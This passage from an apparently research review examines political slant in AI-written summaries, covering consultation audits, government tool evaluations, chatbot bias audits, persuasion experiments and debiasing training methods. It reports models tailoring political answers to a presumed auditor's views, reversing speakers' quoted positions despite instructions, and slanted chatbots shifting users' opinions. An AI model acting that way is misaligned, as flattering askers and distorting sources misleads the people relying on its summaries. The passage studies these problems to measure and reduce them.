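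Length may explain a small part of the gap between the most distrustful group, which averaged 0.31, and the best-covered group, which averaged 0.65. The shortest fifth of submissions scored about 0.04 lower than otherwise similar ones. Style may matter as well. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 counted as excluded both times, when about 54 would be expected if the two results were unrelated. These people may hold unpopular views on both topics, or they may write in a way that doesn't resemble a government report.

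Mahajan compared the official summaries with a random baseline. He drew six respondents at random, treated their submissions as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. On education, the random submissions had an average coverage of 0.565, against 0.514 for the official summary. On trust, they averaged 0.579, against 0.533. He concludes that the official summaries represented the public worse than randomly chosen respondents would have.

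But the comparison favours the random respondents. They answered the same questions as the other respondents, in the same informal style, and often repeated the questions' words. Each submission could also combine answers to three questions, so six submissions would usually contain much more material than six sentences. Mahajan's methods include a restyled version of the official summary, meant to separate vocabulary from content, but his main results give no score for it. A fairer baseline would have a model rewrite the six random submissions as six sentences of official prose.

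Mahajan also compares key phrases, of which his software extracted 2,272 from the education submissions and 30 from the summary. About 77% of the summary's phrases matched something respondents wrote, but only 13% of respondents' phrases matched the summary. Any short summary would produce this imbalance, though Mahajan regards it as inconsistent with "good-faith compression". If each of the 30 phrases matched a different one of the 2,272, all of the summary's phrases would have a match, but only 1.3% of respondents' phrases would. The reported 13% is higher only because one summary phrase could match many of the respondents' phrases.

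The audit also cannot show that AI caused the low scores. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) explains that models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sorted the responses into themes, and that people reviewed the results at several stages. Staff then paraphrased some of the output in the report and copied some of it directly. A human editor could have dropped an argument that the models had found. The department describes the result as "thorough, unbiased reporting", but the only accuracy figure it gives is a success rate of at least 90% in sorting responses. That figure does not measure whether a correctly sorted response had any effect on the final text.

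The official report also contains some criticism, which a sentence-by-sentence score can miss. Its passage on trust says many people "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI", and a later section, which Mahajan did not audit, says respondents were divided.

Mahajan accepts that low coverage is a reason to investigate, not proof of exclusion. He gives the example of a summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement", which he considers a faithful generalisation that would score poorly. But that summary loses the strength of the objection, so it isn't clearly faithful. His audit is most useful for choosing which submissions people should read. About 170 submissions from the most distrustful group fell below the cut-off on trust. The Canadian government has published the responses, so one person could read those submissions in a few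 days and list any arguments missing from the report.

### What the British evaluations tested

British evaluations of similar tools are much more favourable, but they tested a stage before the final summary is written. The government's tool, Consult, drafts a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a model then marks which themes each response mentions. Officials write the report themselves, using the count for each theme.

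*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes Consult's first test on a live consultation, which was about Scottish rules for non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Reviewers left Consult's choice of themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Its average F1 score, which falls when themes are missed or wrongly added, was 0.76. In an earlier evaluation, the score was 0.81 when two people's choices of themes were compared with each other.

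The evaluation describes Consult's theme rankings as "near-identical" to the reviewers'. Themes moved by about one place or less on average, but some moved by up to five. In its example question, the top two themes swapped places, although the evaluation describes the top three as unchanged. Consult counted 318 mentions of one theme and 277 of the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329, so a minister told only the most common concern would have heard a different one depending on which count was used.

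Consult was much worse at noticing that a theme was missing. Reviewers marked responses as "Other" 793 times, and Consult did so 47 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes, some were for negative responses that fitted none of the themes, and others marked new points that the list of themes did not cover. The reviewers later found most of these new points in Consult's original, longer list, so they had been lost when that list was shortened.

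The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a larger test, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation about disability benefits. Agreement between Consult and a reviewer scored 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator, which built the tool, concludes that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process.

The test's design makes reviewers likely to agree with Consult more than with each other, even if Consult is no better than a person. Reviewers corrected themes that Consult had already chosen, and two people who correct the same draft in different places will each end up closer to the draft than to each other. Reviewers left 73% of responses unchanged. If they chose what to change independently, two reviewers would both leave the same response unchanged only about 53% of the time (0.73² ≈ 0.53). In fact, reviewers gave identical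 answers 65% of the time, which is still below 73%.

In a fairer test, people assign themes without seeing the machine's answers. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports such a test of a similar tool. The tool's F1 score was 0.75 in this blind test, compared with 0.93 when people corrected its work. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the tool's answers may not account for the whole difference. In the blind test, the tool also found about 75% of the themes that people had found, which is respectable but means that a quarter would have been lost without human review.

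Neither department found that its tool did worse for particular groups. The Incubator compared respondents who reported a health condition or disability with those who did not, and the Department for Transport compared several demographic groups. These are useful checks for inclusion bias, but they don't cover political opinion. A tool could be equally accurate for disabled and non-disabled people and still miss the objections of a policy's opponents.

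Rare points also need their own test. When the Incubator compared rankings, it excluded any theme in fewer than 5% of responses, so it would have left out one landlord's warning that the rent bill accidentally covers hotel rooms. The Department for Transport's tool lists rare themes separately as "golden insights", so officials can at least see them.

So Consult could count themes well and the Canadian summaries could still leave people out. To compare them properly, a researcher would have to follow the same responses from the list of themes to the published report.

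### Persons, arguments or shares of opinion

These studies also differ on what a summary should represent fairly. Cunningham and colleagues score each speaker, so they treat fairness as owed to individual people. A list of themes without counts would be fair to arguments, because it would include each one regardless of how many people made it. Consult's counts show how common each opinion is among respondents.

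Suppose 12 people speak about the rent bill. Eight tenants say the cap will let them stay in their homes, three landlords say it will leave them unable to afford repairs, and a hotel owner points out the drafting error. A summary could say:

> Eight of the 12 speakers supported the cap because it would let them stay in their homes. Three opposed it because they could not afford repairs. One warned that the draft also covers hotel rooms.

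A summary that fairly reports the arguments and the share of people holding each opinion is still unfair to individual speakers if it doesn't show what each of them said. That hardly matters to an official who wants to improve the bill, but it would matter a great deal if the speakers were members of parliament, because voters need to know what their own representative argued.

Fairness to persons is therefore the right standard for debates, within limits. A minister who announces a change in policy deserves more space than a member who repeats an earlier point. A reasonable minimum is to include every speaker's position, correctly attributed, even if the detail varies. For a long debate, a table of speakers and positions below the main text could meet this minimum.

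Giving every respondent to a consultation equal space in the summary can favour organised groups. If a landlords' association gets 500 members to submit the same letter, the summary would repeat its argument 500 times. Mahajan's software keeps one of each set of near-identical submissions and deletes the rest as spam, which preserves the argument but loses the number of people who endorsed it. This made little difference in Canada, where he removed only two submissions per topic, but in another consultation it could remove most of one side's submissions.

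Figures for how many people held each view are useful but easy to misread. Canada's official report gave no such figures, so BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* searched the responses for keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. BetaKit concluded that the public was divided, but a keyword doesn't reveal a person's opinion. Its list for ethical harms included "privacy", so the search would also count someone who wrote that privacy fears were exaggerated.

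Even an accurate count describes only the people who chose to respond. Among the 1,860 Canadian participants who named their sector, 35% worked in information technology or cybersecurity, far above that sector's share of the workforce. A summary should therefore say "60% of respondents", not "60% of Canadians".

A consultation summary that reports numbers should count identical letters separately, so readers can see how large a campaign was and what everyone else thought.

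## Audits of political bias and the judgement of readers

Most audits of political bias in language models test how a chatbot answers political questions. The model gets a question about abortion or taxes but no document, so only its training and prompt limit what it writes, whereas a summariser also has a source to follow. A model that argues for rent control when asked might still summarise a rent control bill fairly, as clerks with strong opinions routinely do. But the audits contain much evidence on slant, and some of their methods also work on summaries.

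### Political questionnaires

In the simplest audit, researchers give a model a questionnaire written for people and score its answers. The Political Compass Test, for example, uses 62 statements to place a person on an economic scale and a social one. Questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, and most studies that use them place the leading models left of centre. But the model usually has to choose from fixed answers, which ordinary users rarely ask it to do.

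Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected 30,990 responses. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the 500 survey questions that most divided the two parties. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican" and rose to between 85% and 93% when it began "As a progressive Democrat".

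Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to describe the likely author of a question with no stated identity. In 94% of cases, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard audit partly measures how a model adapts to a presumed left-leaning academic. The models may instead lean left by default and treat "As a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative answer. The two researchers acknowledge that a model's account of what the asker wants may not reflect how it produced its answer.

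On either reading, a single score is a poor guide to how a model will treat different users. This matters for tools such as Parlex, whose prompt can include an official's role. A tester could ask for a summary of the rent bill once as an employee of a tenants' union and once as an employee of a landlords' association, then compare the coverage gaps.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) uses a design closer to legislation. It has models predict votes and compares the results with how real parties voted in parliament. This replaces a questionnaire's somewhat arbitrary statements with decisions that legislators faced. But it measures which side a model would take on a bill, not how the model would describe the bill to someone else.

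### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October, describes a test that uses open questions. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One liberal prompt mentions "racist border militarization", while its conservative counterpart begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, a version that reasons before it answers, grades each response for five faults:

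- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

On a bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. One of the three most common faults was one-sided coverage, the fault most like a coverage gap in a summary.

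OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show any sign of political bias. The figure is low largely because people seldom ask about politics. If 1% of responses concerned politics, almost 1% of those could show bias without contradicting the estimate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month later, tests models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair take opposite political sides on the same topic, such as one for a persuasive essay in favour of Republican healthcare policy and one for an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two responses are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

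Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. However, the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic says that system prompts can change the scores noticeably. Tokenfeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially it promises* reports that two 2026 models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, scored 95% and 96%. So many scores are now close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish the best models well.

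A high score also doesn't mean that each response is balanced. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than the other models, but did so in only 46% of its responses. That makes sense for persuasive essays. But a summariser that gave tenants Summary A and landlords Summary B could do well on such a test, because it would serve both equally. For summaries, the tester should keep the user the same and pair opposed bills.

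### Who should grade the answers?

Both companies used their own models as graders. Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who writes Free Systems, objects that a model may not detect biases it shares and that the public is unlikely to trust a company that grades its own models. In his research, models' ratings of slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans.

Anthropic checked its grader against others. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgements, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. The models were consistent with each other, but two graders with the same bias would be too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one kind of disagreement from a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed.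 Claude marked such pairs as failures because that response had not done what the user asked. A grader that judged as GPT-5 did could pass a summary of the rent bill that mentions "differing views on housing" and none of the six provisions.

### Outside audits

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, combines four measures. One compares models' wording with speeches in Congress. Rozado found 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans use much more than Democrats, such as "tax increases". He then counted how often each set appeared in thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures that the models wrote. As a check, he applied the method to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated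 at 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of the outlets' politics.

All the chatbots' wording was closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'. Their policy recommendations, tone towards 290 public figures and answers to three questionnaires leaned the same way. But a model that Rozado had trained to be right-wing used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. He suggests that Democrats' favourite phrases may be more common in everyday English. If so, a model with no slant would appear to lean left on the wording measure.

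The phrase count would need another correction for bills, because any fair summary of a minimum wage bill has to include "minimum wage", which is on the Democratic list. A tester could count only the partisan phrases that appear in the summary but not in the bill.

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models a set of political questions taken from earlier research at Stanford and Dartmouth. A reporter scored whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments. The figures for the other models included 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

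The Post had limited answers to 30 words. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeats the experiment on two of the models and removes the restrictions one at a time. The first row below gives the Post's results, and the other rows give the replication's.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's prompt | 80.0% | 43.3% |
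| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The "fringe" questions were ones where few people in one party held the view assigned to that party, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. Removing them changes what is tested as well as how, so the first three rows are the most useful for judging the prompt's effect. The system prompt also told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the replication found some signs that the word "essay" encouraged them to argue for one side.

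The effect of the word limit matters to anyone who commissions short summaries, such as Summary A (16 words) and Summary B (14 words). If a model leans slightly towards one side's arguments, it may drop the other side's first when space is tight, so an agency should test its summariser at the length it will use.

Even without the limit, an answer could mention both sides and still favour one. When two newer models rescored the answers more strictly, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for left-leaning arguments, although most of those also gave right-leaning arguments real consideration.

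### Do these results carry over to summaries?

Experiments in which models worked from other people's opinions show that having a source does not always constrain a model enough to prevent slant. A source should still reduce slant, because a model summarising a document about rent control doesn't have to decide whether rent control works.

Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, had seven models write 10,850 news articles from collections of opposing political statements. Between 33% and 38% of the quotations in the articles reversed the speaker's position, so that a supporter of a policy seemed to oppose it, even though Yoo and Shin had instructed the models not to distort the statements. The articles also leaned left, and few were neutral even when the models received equal numbers of opinions from each side.

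Writing a news article gives a model more freedom than writing a summary, so these rates probably overstate the risk for a tool that only condenses a document. But a consultation report that quotes respondents is similar to a news article. If a report had 30 quotations and a third were reversed, ten people would appear to hold the opposite of their real view. Software can search for each quotation in the original responses and flag any that doesn't match word for word, but it can't check paraphrases this way.

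Rewriting can also change a text's position, more often in one direction than the other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares human texts with versions that models produced from them. In one of its results on abortion, 1.69% of the texts in favour came out against, while 16.64% of the texts against came out in favour. If a consultation received 500 responses on each side and a model changed them at those rates, about 8 supporters would become opponents and 83 opponents would become supporters, so an even split would look like 575 in favour and 425 against. Software classified the texts' positions, so some apparent reversals may be classification errors. An agency could check by having people read the reversed cases.

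Few studies measure both a model's political answers and its handling of documents. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, come close by giving models both political questionnaires and news articles to label. Commercial models gave more culturally progressive answers than models with public weights. On the news task, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. A model that treated its own left-wing views as the centre should instead label neutral articles as right-leaning. Labelling differs from summarising, but the result is a reason not to predict how a model handles documents from its answers to political questionnaires.

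*Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) gives more direct evidence of framing, drawn from news summaries. It covers 27 systems, and several language models framed the news more often than human writers did. Frequent framing does not necessarily favour one party, though, because different frames may favour different sides.

A better study would give the same models a questionnaire and a set of paired bills, then check whether the models with the most left-wing answers also had the largest coverage gaps in that direction. It would need more than the six models typical of these audits, because with six, even a correlation of 0.8 falls just short of statistical significance.

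Testers can also change the names in a document. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, swapped names in otherwise identical texts and collected 1.9 billion data points. Models treated left-wing politicians more favourably than right-wing ones. Training models to follow instructions reduced the bias, but larger models were more biased. Rozado, by contrast, found a milder lean in models without instruction training, though he warns that their incoherent answers may have hidden some of the lean.

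Name-swapping suits legislation because most bills have a named sponsor. A tester could put a Democrat's name on 20 copies of the rent bill and a Republican's on another 20, then have the AI summarise all 40. Since the copies are otherwise identical, any consistent difference between the two sets of summaries, in wording or in choice of provisions, would come from the name.

### What makes a text seem slanted

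Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer of Stanford asked 10,007 Americans to judge pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 evaluations, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies.

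This method ranks developers quite differently from some of the other audits.

| Audit | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado's four measures, January 2025 | Gemini 1.5 among the most biased | GPT-4o among the most biased | Grok the second least biased |
| Ratings by Americans, May 2025 | Least slanted | Most slanted | Second most slanted |
| Anthropic's paired test, November 2025 | 97% even-handed | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
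| Washington Post, June 2026 | 7% left-leaning only | 80% left-leaning only | 40% left-leaning only |

The audits disagree partly because they tested different versions of the models and partly because they measured different things. For example, Grok could write equally good essays for both parties on request and still choose left-leaning arguments when nobody specified a side. An agency that used one of these rankings to choose a summariser might have bought a different product if it had used another ranking.

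The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance, and respondents, especially Republicans, then saw less slant. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". Readers saw an Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty as left-leaning. It said that abolition promotes fairness and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both positions and said that the states remain divided.

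That answer improved in two ways at once. It covered more arguments, and it sounded more cautious. For a summary the difference matters, because a model could learn the tone without the content:

> The bill takes a careful approach to a complex issue and seeks to balance the interests of both sides.

This sentence contains all four words but none of the rent bill's provisions. It also slightly favours the sponsors by calling their bill careful and balanced. Readers who had not seen the bill might well rate the sentence as less slanted than a plain statement of the 5% cap and the $10,000 fines. Researchers could separate the effects of completeness and cautious wording by testing four summaries: complete and cautious, complete and plain, incomplete and cautious, and incomplete and plain.

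### How much summaries change opinions

Experiments suggest that slanted summaries affect readers, which makes perceived slant matter more. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and the control pages had no summary. The table gives the difference from the control group in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

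| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

An effect of 0.25 is modest. The average reader of the favourable summary would be more favourable than about 60% of the control group. But the two summaries moved attitudes in opposite directions, so their readers ended up about half a standard deviation apart. The harm summaries have a larger effect in the table, but the difference was not statistically significant.

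A harm summary lowered attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more when it appeared at the top of the page than when it appeared in the middle. Benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the issue, which is worrying for legislation because most readers of a bill summary have never heard of the bill. However, Xu and colleagues wrote the summaries to take a side, so the experiment measured the effect of slant but not how slanted real search summaries are.

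Conversation with a biased chatbot can have larger effects. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal, conservative or neutral prompt. In one task, participants discussed obscure topics with it, including covenant marriages, which are harder to end in divorce, and the Lacey Act, an American wildlife law. About 81% of their opening messages asked what the topic was, so many participants were in effect asking for a summary.

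On topics that liberals usually support, participants in both parties who used the conservative chatbot had about four times the odds of a larger shift to the right as those who used the neutral one. The liberal chatbot had no significant extra effect on those topics. In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.0) and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

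People who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, so labelling Summary A as written from the tenant's side may protect readers less than its author hopes. People who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less, but the researchers did not assign that knowledge at random, so it may not be the cause.

The neutral chatbot also changed opinions. It declined to take a stance on 76% of the Political Compass questions, yet it moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position on topics that liberals usually support. It may have framed those topics favourably, or people may have liked the Lacey Act once they knew what it did. Neither a questionnaire nor a measurement of opinions before and after can separate those explanations.

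Wording can change people's answers even when two questions have the same practical meaning. In an American poll experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of people said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. A ballot title for the rent bill could ask voters to "allow rent rises of up to 5%" or "forbid rent rises above 5%". The effect might be smaller on a ballot, because many voters will already have heard the campaigns' arguments. It could be larger for an obscure measure if the title is all that voters read.

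### Can readers set the standard?

Asking readers whether a summary is fair has the advantage that neither the developer nor the government decides. The hostile media effect is a problem, since partisans may reject even a fair summary as biased against them. But it does not seem to have dominated the American ratings of chatbots, because Democrats mostly did not see a right-wing slant in the answers that Republicans saw as left-wing. According to Free Systems, all groups also rated unslanted answers as higher in quality. Those respondents were members of the public judging many topics, however, and landlords may be less forgiving when they judge a summary of a bill under which they could be fined $10,000.

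A tester can estimate this hostility by including the full list of the bill's provisions among the texts. Suppose landlords rate the list as 10 points too favourable to tenants, and tenants rate it as 10 points too favourable to landlords. If landlords rate a new summary as 25 points too favourable to tenants, only the extra 15 points count against the summary.

Conversely, a cautious summary could win equal approval from tenants and landlords by telling both very little. Hall himself calls neutrality "not a panacea" and accepts that matters of fact or principle may sometimes outweigh perceptions of slant.

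Measuring opinions avoids both problems. A true summary should change some minds, so the right comparison is with people who read the whole bill, not with people who read nothing. Here are some invented results for the rent bill, with average support on a scale from 0 to 100:

| What people read | Tenants' support | Landlords' support |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 30 |
| The full bill | 66 | 38 |
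| Summary A | 78 | 30 |
| Summary B | 62 | 22 |

Reading the full bill makes tenants slightly less supportive, perhaps because they learn that newer buildings are exempt, and makes landlords less opposed, perhaps because they learn about the repair fund. Summary A doesn't change landlords' support, so for them it would pass a test that required zero change. But compared with the full bill, it leaves landlords' support 8 points lower and tenants' support 12 points higher. Summary B leaves both groups' support lower than the full bill does, by 4 points for tenants and 16 for landlords.

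Such an experiment is affordable for testing a tool, but not for testing every summary. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 150 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference. Comparing one summary with the full bill among both tenants and landlords would take four groups, or about 600 people.

Long bills are harder, because few participants would read ninety pages carefully. Researchers could instead give participants a complete list of provisions, or pay a smaller number to spend a day on the bill with a lawyer available to answer questions.

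Loaded language in the source can also distort the comparison. If the rent bill defines any rise above 5% as "rent gouging", people who read the full text may support it partly because of that phrase. A plain summary would then seem to lower support unfairly, though it only left out the sponsors' advocacy. The comparison group should therefore read a version of the bill that omits the title, findings and loaded labels but keeps every duty, right, exemption and penalty.

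## Training for neutrality and checking it

A developer whose summariser slants its summaries has four options. The easiest is to change the prompt. Another is to change the procedure around the model, for example by having it write several drafts and keeping the best. The other two change the model itself, by training it either on examples of good summaries or with a reward, which is a score given to each summary so that training can make high-scoring summaries more likely. Agencies that buy a finished model can usually change only the prompt and the procedure.

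### Prompts and procedures

Asking a model to be fair is an unreliable remedy. Instructions to be accurate, to be unbiased or to give speakers equal attention all backfired in at least one of the experiments described earlier. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found a more specific side effect. They had 13 openly available models summarise sets of news articles from left, centre and right outlets, and then tried four debiasing prompts on the mid-sized models. They scored the summaries on five measures:

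- the share of sentences with a neutral tone;
- the balance between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sentences;
- how closely the summary's political mix matched that of the articles;
- the share of the people, places and organisations in the articles that the summary named;
- whether the summary kept the articles' attitude towards the most prominent of them.

No model family did well on all five measures. The debiasing prompts changed the first three substantially, sometimes for the better, but hardly affected the last. In all three families, they also reduced the share of names kept in the summary. A summary can sound more balanced partly because it mentions fewer of the people involved, which would make it less useful to a minister who wants to know which groups object to a bill.

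Changing the procedure has worked better. For instance, summarising a debate in three stages reduced the advantage of early speakers. In *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026), a model restates a question in the opposite framing, writes guidelines for a fair answer and then revises its first answer. On a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes, this cut the average bias of eight fairly small models by 93% and the difference between the two framings by 92%. Other debiasing prompts lowered the average bias but sometimes widened the difference between framings.

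A developer could adapt Lim and colleagues' method to summaries, which they did not test. After writing Summary B of the rent bill, a model would draft the version a tenants' group might prefer, find that only this version mentions the right to withhold rent, and add that right to B. The model would also need the list of provisions to catch anything both versions left out.

Another procedure is to generate many summaries and keep the best. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) gave a small Llama model opinion articles from the American left and right and asked it to summarize one side's view. The model wrote nine versions, and a second model picked the one with the best scores for coverage and faithfulness. The researchers then used the scores to train the Llama model to prefer its higher-scoring summaries. Human annotators counted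 how many of the articles' key points each summary included or omitted, and how many points it invented.

| Method | Included | Omitted | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Model criticises and revises its draft | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Best of nine drafts | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Training on the ranked drafts | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Training helped most, but even the trained model left out about 60% of the key points on the side it was supposed to represent. The summaries were short and came from a model with 8 billion parameters, so a current model would probably do better, though the methods may still rank in the same order.

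Ri and colleagues also tested their judges before relying on them. They built 370 summaries with a known number of correct and false key points and checked which automatic scores correlated with those numbers. For coverage, a language model's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values, compared with 0.47 for ROUGE. An agency could run a similar test by deleting provisions from complete summaries of bills and checking whether its judge lowers the score.

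### Learning from neutral examples

*NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to train a model for neutrality using examples. The researchers collected 3,564 news stories from AllSides, each with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article and a neutral summary written by an expert. They trained BART, a small language model from before the chatbot era, to write a neutral headline for each story and then a neutral summary.

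The framing score is the total emotional arousal of the clearly positive and negative words in a text, excluding any word that also appears in the expert's summary. The source articles scored 10.40, and summaries from the model trained on neutral examples scored 2.53. But a version of BART trained only on ordinary news summaries already scored 3.32, so most of the drop didn't come from the neutral examples. Some of it may not reflect tone at all, because a shorter text has fewer words to count.

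The trained model also made more factual errors than a version that skipped the headline. It scored 46% on a question-answering test of faithfulness, compared with 58.5% for the other version. In one of the paper's examples, the source article reports that Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee requested documents from 81 people and organisations. The model's sentence was calm and impartial, but it wrongly attributed the request to the House Select Committee on Intelligence.

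The models are now obsolete, but the approach would suit legislation because the Congressional Research Service has written bill summaries for decades. A model trained on those summaries would learn both the analysts' plain wording and their habits of omission, and nobody has checked the summaries for coverage gaps.

### Rewarding fair coverage

Preference tuning needs only pairs of summaries in which one is better than the other. In the common method called direct preference optimisation, training increases this quantity:

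> *m* = β × [log(*p*(better) ÷ *p*₀(better)) − log(*p*(worse) ÷ *p*₀(worse))]

*p* is the probability the model now assigns to a summary, *p*₀ is the probability it assigned before training, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. If training doubles the probability of the better summary and halves the probability of the worse one, *m* rises from 0 to about 1.39β. The model never receives a definition of fairness, so what it learns about fairness depends on how the developer chose the pairs.

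*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) introduces FairPO, a method that creates training pairs by changing the source. Suppose a model summarises letters about the rent bill and over-represents the tenants. FairPO has the model summarise the letters again with a few of the tenants' letters removed, and once more with a few of the landlords' letters removed instead. Of the three summaries, the one that covers the two groups most equally becomes the better example in the pair, and the one that covers them least equally becomes the worse example. FairPO also gives more weight to pairs that correct a bias running through the whole collection.

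They report two measures, and a lower score is fairer on both. The first is the average imbalance within individual summaries. The second is the imbalance across all the summaries combined, where a lean towards tenants in one can cancel a lean towards landlords in another. The table averages results from product reviews and two sets of tweets.

| Model | Within each summary: before | After | Across all summaries: before | After |
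|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 5.14 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Mistral | 5.12 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 | 5.11 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.46 |

The overall bias fell by 62% to 73%, but the imbalance within a typical summary fell by only 12% to 21%. On tweets labelled left, centre or right, that imbalance fell by only 6% to 11%. A developer could therefore truthfully say that training had removed most of the bias, while the reader of any one summary noticed little change. Someone deciding how to vote on the rent bill reads one summary of it, so the imbalance within each summary is the more relevant measure.

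Li and colleagues also had people compare 30 pairs of review summaries. The raters judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and the one from ordinary preference tuning fairer in 9. Li and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but a simple sign test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the human evidence is weak. The results on quality are clearer, with FairPO leaving it about the same and a prompt for fair summaries making Gemma 2's much worse. A judge model chose Gemma 2's original summaries over the prompted ones more often, by 43 percentage points for fluency and 51 for factual accuracy.

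### The developers' written rules

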